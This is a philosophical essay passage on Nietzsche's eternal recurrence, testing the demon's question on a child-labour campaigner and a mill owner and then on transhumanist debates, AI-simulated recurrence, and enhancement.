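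### The campaigner

The demand for unconditional affirmation is hardest to meet for people who want to end something. Katsafanas, prompted by Paul Loeb, considers someone whose affirmation of life depends on the possibility of eliminating dire poverty. If the world does not recur, poverty might one day end for good, so it is unclear why it should matter that this person could not affirm a world in which poverty always returned.

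Katsafanas relies on the example of the sick partner here too, but it only partly supports his argument. The devoted partner would stay through the illness and still give almost anything for a cure. If affirming life is like this, you can affirm a life in which poverty returns and go on hating poverty. Nietzsche's *amor fati* requires more than this, because it means loving one's fate and not merely enduring it.

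Suppose Martha lives in a country where children work in textile mills. She campaigns for thirty years to have child labour banned, and succeeds. She meets her husband in the movement, and she neglects her son because of it. In her old age, the demon visits her. Nietzsche's texts support at least three readings of what he wants her to will again.

| What returns | Where Nietzsche asks for it | Martha's answer |
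|---|---|---|
| Her campaign | Notebook entry 11[143], on everything you want to do | Yes, without hesitation |
| Her life | §341, where the demon says that this life will return | Yes, with a pang about her son |
| The world, including the mills | "The Drunken Song", where wanting one moment back means loving the world | No |

*Ecce Homo* also supports the widest scope, since Nietzsche writes there that "nothing in existence may be subtracted". But Martha's answers seem reasonable. She refuses to will the whole world because she thinks that children should not work in mills, the same value that led her to campaign. Her refusal is therefore evidence for, not against, her full endorsement of that value.

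Zarathustra would tell her that she cannot pick and choose, because all things are entangled. R. Jay Wallace defends a more careful version of this thought, which he summarises in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016). Regret, in his strongest sense, includes a preference that things had gone otherwise, and affirmation is the opposite preference. Wallace thinks that if you affirm something you are deeply attached to, you are also committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. His example is a girl who decides to have a child when she is too young to look after it properly. The decision remains wrong, but because she loves the child, she can no longer regret it.

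Wallace accepts much of this reasoning. He argues that the projects that give comfortable people's lives meaning may depend on injustices nobody could endorse, and that the people we love may exist only because a war brought their ancestors together. Our attachments may therefore commit us to affirming atrocities. If they do, nobody could honestly say yes to their own life without being ready to will the whole of world history too, and Wallace sees this as the grain of truth in Nietzsche's doctrine.

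The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (2014), quotes an important exception, Wallace's case of a parent who celebrates the firefighter who saved the children but deeply regrets having caused the fire. The parent would much rather have had neither the fire nor the rescue, so the parent's affirmation of the rescue does not extend to the fire. Nagel then wonders about the firefighter, whose working life would have no meaning if there were no fires.

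Martha is in the firefighter's position. If she would gladly give up her whole career for a world in which no child had ever worked in a mill, she can be proud of the campaign without affirming the mills. Her marriage is a harder case, because she loves her husband and would never have met him without the mills. Wallace thinks cases like this lead to "deep ambivalence", in which a person cannot avoid both affirming and regretting the same thing. Nagel would rather put a "statute of limitations" on affirmation, so that we can treat the parts of the past we did not create as given. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is surprised at how little Wallace does to defend the affirmation dynamic.

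Even if Wallace is right about the marriage, Martha may still endorse her values. Frankfurt treated wholeheartedness as an ideal, but Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence can contribute to a person's wellbeing. Martha's ambivalence also seems accurate, because something terrible led to something she loves.

A defender of Nietzsche might suggest that Martha should fight child labour while it exists and affirm it once it is over. Wallace allows a similar combination. He thinks deaf people can look back and be glad of their deafness, because of the lives they have built around it, and still choose hearing for their children. But this depends on the difference between looking back and looking forward. If the demon is right, that difference disappears, because Martha's past is also her future and the children will work in the mills again.

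In his first note on recurrence, Nietzsche worries about compassion for past suffering, and his remedy is that indifference must have worked deeply in us. Such indifference might make it easier for Martha to say yes, but only by weakening the concern for children that she was supposed to be endorsing.

Suppose that Martha says yes to everything, including the mills, because without them she would have been nobody. Wallace worries about this sort of activist. The *Notre Dame* reviewer quotes his remark that in fighting injustice "one comes to define oneself primarily in terms of the lamentable conditions" one opposes, and objects that most activists are trying to repair things for the future. That is probably true, but if Martha wanted the mills back so that she could close them again, she would resemble the vengeful priest, who needs his enemies. Her unconditional yes would be evidence that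 she cared less about the children than about her campaign.

### The mill owner

The man who owned the largest mill could also pass the test. Suppose he enjoyed his power over the children and his fight with Martha, and doesn't much mind having lost. He has thought about his life and would like all of it again, along with the world that made it possible. He can say yes at every scope, which Martha cannot do.

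Nothing in §341 counts against the owner, because the demon asks only whether he wants his life back, not what it was like for anyone else. The notebook sets no stricter standard, since Nietzsche writes in entry 11[144] that whatever we do, in innumerable repetition, is innocent. If the owner really has examined his values, his yes may even be an accurate sign that he endorses them, but it doesn't show that they are good.

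Some philosophers expect more from reflection. Korsgaard thinks that following it through leads us to Kant's moral philosophy, which rules out the mill owner's way of life. Hume relied on the influence of other people's opinions. His "sensible knave" cheats whenever he can do so without harming the system he profits from. Hume suggests that such a man will find it hard to think well of himself, because we constantly survey our own conduct through the eyes of others and feel their disapproval. Hume admitted that this does not work on everyone, but it gives a cruel person some reason for discomfort. The demon, however, comes to the mill owner when he is alone and does not ask him to consider how the children saw him.

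## Applying the question to enhanced humans and AI

Only a few writers have applied eternal recurrence to futures shaped by new technology, and most of them are arguing about transhumanism, the programme of improving human beings by technical means. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, defines it as a family of philosophies that aim to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". Many transhumanists hope this will lead to posthumans, whose abilities would far exceed ours. This sounds much like Zarathustra's hope for the overhuman, and the debate began over whether the two hopes are really alike.

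### The overhuman without recurrence

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, saw only "surface-level similarities" between transhumanism and Nietzsche's thought. He thought Nietzsche was interested in the personal growth of a few exceptional people and not in technology, whereas transhumanists inherited a concern for individual liberty and everyone's welfare from the Enlightenment. Bostrom suggested that transhumanists have at least as much in common with the utilitarian John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche.

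Stefan Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replied that the similarities are fundamental. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both respect science, think that human nature and values change, and want people to surpass what they now are. Nietzsche expected this to happen mainly through education, but Sorgner thinks genetic engineering may be a kind of education and points out that Nietzsche never excluded technology.

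Transhumanists define "posthuman" differently. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary expected a new species, and called the transitional people who lead to it "transhumans". Bostrom counts anyone as posthuman who has a capacity far beyond what people can now reach without new technology, so you might become posthuman and still be yourself. Sorgner thinks the overhuman resembles Esfandiary's posthuman, because Nietzsche held that every species has fixed limits. The difference matters because the demon asks about your own life, which could include a posthuman future on Bostrom's definition but not on Esfandiary's.

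Sorgner also thinks that Nietzsche gives transhumanists a reason they lack for wanting posthumans, which is that the overhuman gives meaning to the lives of people who no longer believe in heaven. He mentions that recurrence is closely related to this idea, but sets it aside.

More (2010), in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, agreed about the similarities and added that the influence was direct, since Nietzsche had shaped the 1990 essay in which More introduced the word "transhumanism", not yet knowing that Huxley had used it first. But More rejected recurrence, calling it "a bizarre piece of metaphysics" and part of Nietzsche's denial of progress, and concluded that it "cannot be reconciled with transhumanism". He accepted that Nietzsche thought recurrence inseparable from the overhuman, but argued that an opponent of philosophical systems could hardly object to transhumanists adopting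 only some of his ideas. Sorgner's reply to More was milder, saying that recurrence and the overhuman "are not logically inseparable".

Paul Loeb, in *Nietzsche's Transhumanism* (2011), disagrees with both of them. He calls Nietzsche's link between the overhuman and recurrence the "single most important divergence" from the transhumanist debate and thinks transhumanists should learn from it.

Loeb first argues that progress is possible within each cycle. Sisyphus gets his stone to the top of the hill every time, and likewise, if we create a stronger and healthier species, we will create it in every cycle. We cannot make progress from one cycle to the next, but nobody will survive the end of a cycle to be disappointed. Loeb even finds recurrence comforting, because it brings back achievements that in linear time would eventually decay for good. This is a good answer to More, though the small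 man also returns, and that thought kept Zarathustra in bed for a week.

Loeb more boldly claims that transhumanist progress is impossible without recurrence. In linear time, the past determines the present and the present has no influence on the past. Natural selection made us, so it also made the values that would guide us in redesigning ourselves. People who hope to escape the genetic lottery through genetic engineering will be following preferences they got from that lottery. But if time is a circle, the past is also the future, and someone strong enough could remember what is to come. Loeb reads *Zarathustra* as the story of a man who learns to do this and leaves messages for his younger self. In this way his later will helps make his past what it was, without changing it. His disciples learn to do the same, and the superhuman species eventually descends from them.

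Few transhumanists will accept this, since they would first have to believe that time is circular. They also do not need to, because the origin of a desire does not determine what people will do with it. Natural selection gave us sexual desire, and people who had that desire invented contraception. Loeb cites the philosopher Jonathan Glover's image, borrowed from Otto Neurath, of a sailor who must rebuild his boat at sea from its own best parts. Loeb takes this to show how hard it is to break with the past, but a patient sailor could end up with a very different boat. Circular time would not help much either, because any messages from the future would come from people whom natural selection had also produced.

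Another of Loeb's arguments is a problem for anyone who asks the demon's question without believing the demon. He says that if life does not recur, wanting it to recur means wanting life to be other than it is, which is what Nietzsche held against Christians who long for heaven. That seems right about a person who would be miserable to learn that we live only once. But someone can be delighted at the thought of living the same life again without resenting that they won't.

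### Does wanting a successor mean rejecting humanity?

Zamosc (2021), in *Joyful Transhumanism*, agrees with Loeb that transhumanists need recurrence, but he thinks they need it to guard against false or sickly versions of the superhuman ideal. Nietzsche warns against these throughout *Zarathustra*. In the prologue, a jester hurrying across a tightrope leaps over the walker ahead of him, who falls to his death. Later, a young man confesses that he often skips steps when he climbs and is weary of the heights. Zamosc connects this haste with weariness and contempt for the body, and he suspects the same of some transhumanists, especially Ray Kurzweil, who campaigns against death and our biological limits. Their proposals sound to him like "technologically enabled libertinism", in which people use better technology to pursue the same pleasures as before.

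According to Zamosc, Sorgner replies that most transhumanists are naturalists. They do not believe in a soul or another world, so they cannot be longing for one. Zamosc answers that naturalism is no guarantee, and he is right, because you can believe that your body is all you have and still loathe it.

Wanting to improve something does not require loathing it. A piano teacher can hope her pupils will play better than she does without despising her own playing. Max More says that a Nietzschean transhumanist would want to raise others up out of "overflowing personal power or well-being", and he quotes the secret Life tells Zarathustra, that it must always overcome itself.

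The accusation therefore fits some transhumanists and not others, and Katsafanas's idea of conditional affirmation helps to tell them apart. One researcher on ageing might enjoy life and want people to have more of it. Another might be able to bear living in a world with death in it only because he expects science to abolish death for good. If both learned that they would succeed, but that the whole cycle would one day start again with death included, the first would lose very little, like Katsafanas's vaccine scientist. The second would lose what made life bearable, and he is the one who rejects humanity as it is. Zarathustra starts out much like the second researcher, so while More may be right that recurrence is hard for transhumanists to accept, Nietzsche made it hard for his own hero too.

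Zamosc thinks recurrence would cure such a person by teaching love, which does not require recurrence to be true. People can love relatives they cannot stand to be in a room with, and in the same way they can love the past while still hating some of it. They would come to love the creative will in themselves and in everyone else, and accept that human beings will always be bridges to something higher. Zamosc does not think Loeb's messages would help, because the will is tormented by what it actually did, and you would only feel worse if you found that you could send your younger self warnings that changed nothing.

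This view is appealing, and Martha, the campaigner against child labour, could probably accept it. But a love that allows hatred to remain is less demanding than *amor fati*. Zamosc also admits that he has not fully explained how thinking about recurrence would produce this love.

Horvath and Lovász (2025), in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, hold Nietzsche to the stricter standard and conclude that love of fate rules out a transhumanist Nietzsche. They argue that transhumanists cannot accept limits or unavoidable suffering. They also accuse Sorgner of reading selectively, because he treats Goethe as the best example of a higher human but leaves out the "joyful and trusting fatalism" that Nietzsche praises in the same passage. They add that Nietzsche's silence about technology is not evidence that he would have welcomed it, but concede that some of his remarks in *Beyond Good and Evil*, about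 breeding and about ending the rule of chance, are hard to read any other way.

The complaints about Sorgner's reading are fair, but the argument from *amor fati* would rule out too much. If loving fate meant leaving nature alone, it would forbid vaccines. And if everything that happens is necessary, then gene editing is as necessary as an earthquake, and whoever loves fate must love both. Frédéric Balmont makes a similar point in *Nietzsche, Critical Posthumanism, and Transhumanism* (2025), a collection edited by Schussler. He says that Nietzscheans who dislike transhumanism must still accept the eternal recurrence of its achievements, which they happily use in the meantime. Sorgner also has a chapter in the collection. According to Schussler, he now proposes to embrace suffering, using reinterpreted versions of *amor fati* and recurrence, so at least one transhumanist is not trying to abolish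 suffering.

### Recurrence in a simulation

Damian Mingle, in a chapter of the same collection called *Unveiling Infinity*, asks whether AI and virtual reality could give people a tangible model of recurrence. He discusses ecological models that track the cycles of predators and prey, virtual operating rooms where medical students practise the same procedure many times, and therapy in which trauma patients repeatedly revisit a simulation of what happened to them. He thinks living through a simulated recurrence might make people choose more thoughtfully or drive them to despair. These are roughly the two reactions in §341, and he reports no experiment showing which is more likely.

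None of these examples meets the demon's condition that there will be nothing new. An ecological model repeats a pattern, but with different animals each time. The student goes back to operate better and the patient to suffer less, and both depend on remembering the last time. If every session were exactly like the first, including the terror, the therapy would have failed. Mingle considers AI's ability to adapt a scenario to the user a strength of these systems, and he writes of simulated time in which people revisit their decisions, but the demon's condition rules out both.

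A stricter simulation would have to return the user to exactly the same state, with no memory of the earlier run, and then play the same scene. But then the user would not notice the repetition, so Soll's indifference objection would apply again. If the user did notice it, the repetition would not be exact. A computer program could meet the condition more easily than a person in a headset, since a deterministic program that restarts from the same state with the same inputs will do the same things, but it would not remember its first run either.

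### From one life to a shared future

Branston (2023), in *AGI, All Too Human*, draws on Nietzsche to argue against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could take on any kind of task, as people do. The main argument, which does not depend on recurrence, is that people want such a machine as a substitute for the Christian God. But Branston also calls the myth of recurrence "profoundly personal" and says it "cannot be imposed onto another", because the demon only asks the question, and each hearer has to apply it to their own life. If that is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the question to the future of humanity.

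Sorgner distinguishes between adults who choose to enhance themselves, parents who choose their children's genes, and states that choose for everyone. Adults who enhance themselves can sensibly ask the demon's question, although part of their life has not happened yet. Parents cannot answer it for a child. They can ask whether they would want to make this choice countless times, as in Nietzsche's notebook, but their answer will be about themselves rather than the child.

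The question is harder still to apply to a choice made for everyone. Imagine a minister who funds treatments that give most people's descendants long and happy lives but leave the rest poor and despised. The minister might gladly relive her career. Many of the descendants might call the demon a god, while others curse him, and Nietzsche gives no rule for combining their answers. Sorgner suggests elsewhere, in a passage that Loeb quotes, that one completely affirmed moment justifies all the moments before and after it. Within a single life, at least the same person suffers for that moment and enjoys it, whereas in history the posthumans would enjoy a moment that other people had suffered for.

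The demon's hearers also know the life they are being offered, down to the spider and the moonlight, whereas nobody knows a posthuman life in such detail. Sorgner quotes Bostrom's admission that we cannot form a realistic idea of what it would be like. David Roden, another contributor to Schussler's collection, argues that we can evaluate posthumans only by making one or becoming one, but by then the answer would come too late to help us decide whether to do so.

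Someone who hates a part of their past can only change their attitude to it, so Nietzsche's advice to learn to love it makes sense. But if a future we are planning contains something we could not bear to see return, we can still change the plan, and we should do that before we try to love it.

Finally, enhancement could change the people who answer the demon. Zamosc worries that if our love of life came from a pill, we would suspect it was not genuine. A designer could go further and make people who would greet the demon with joy whatever their lives were like. Their joy would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the designer had given them good lives.
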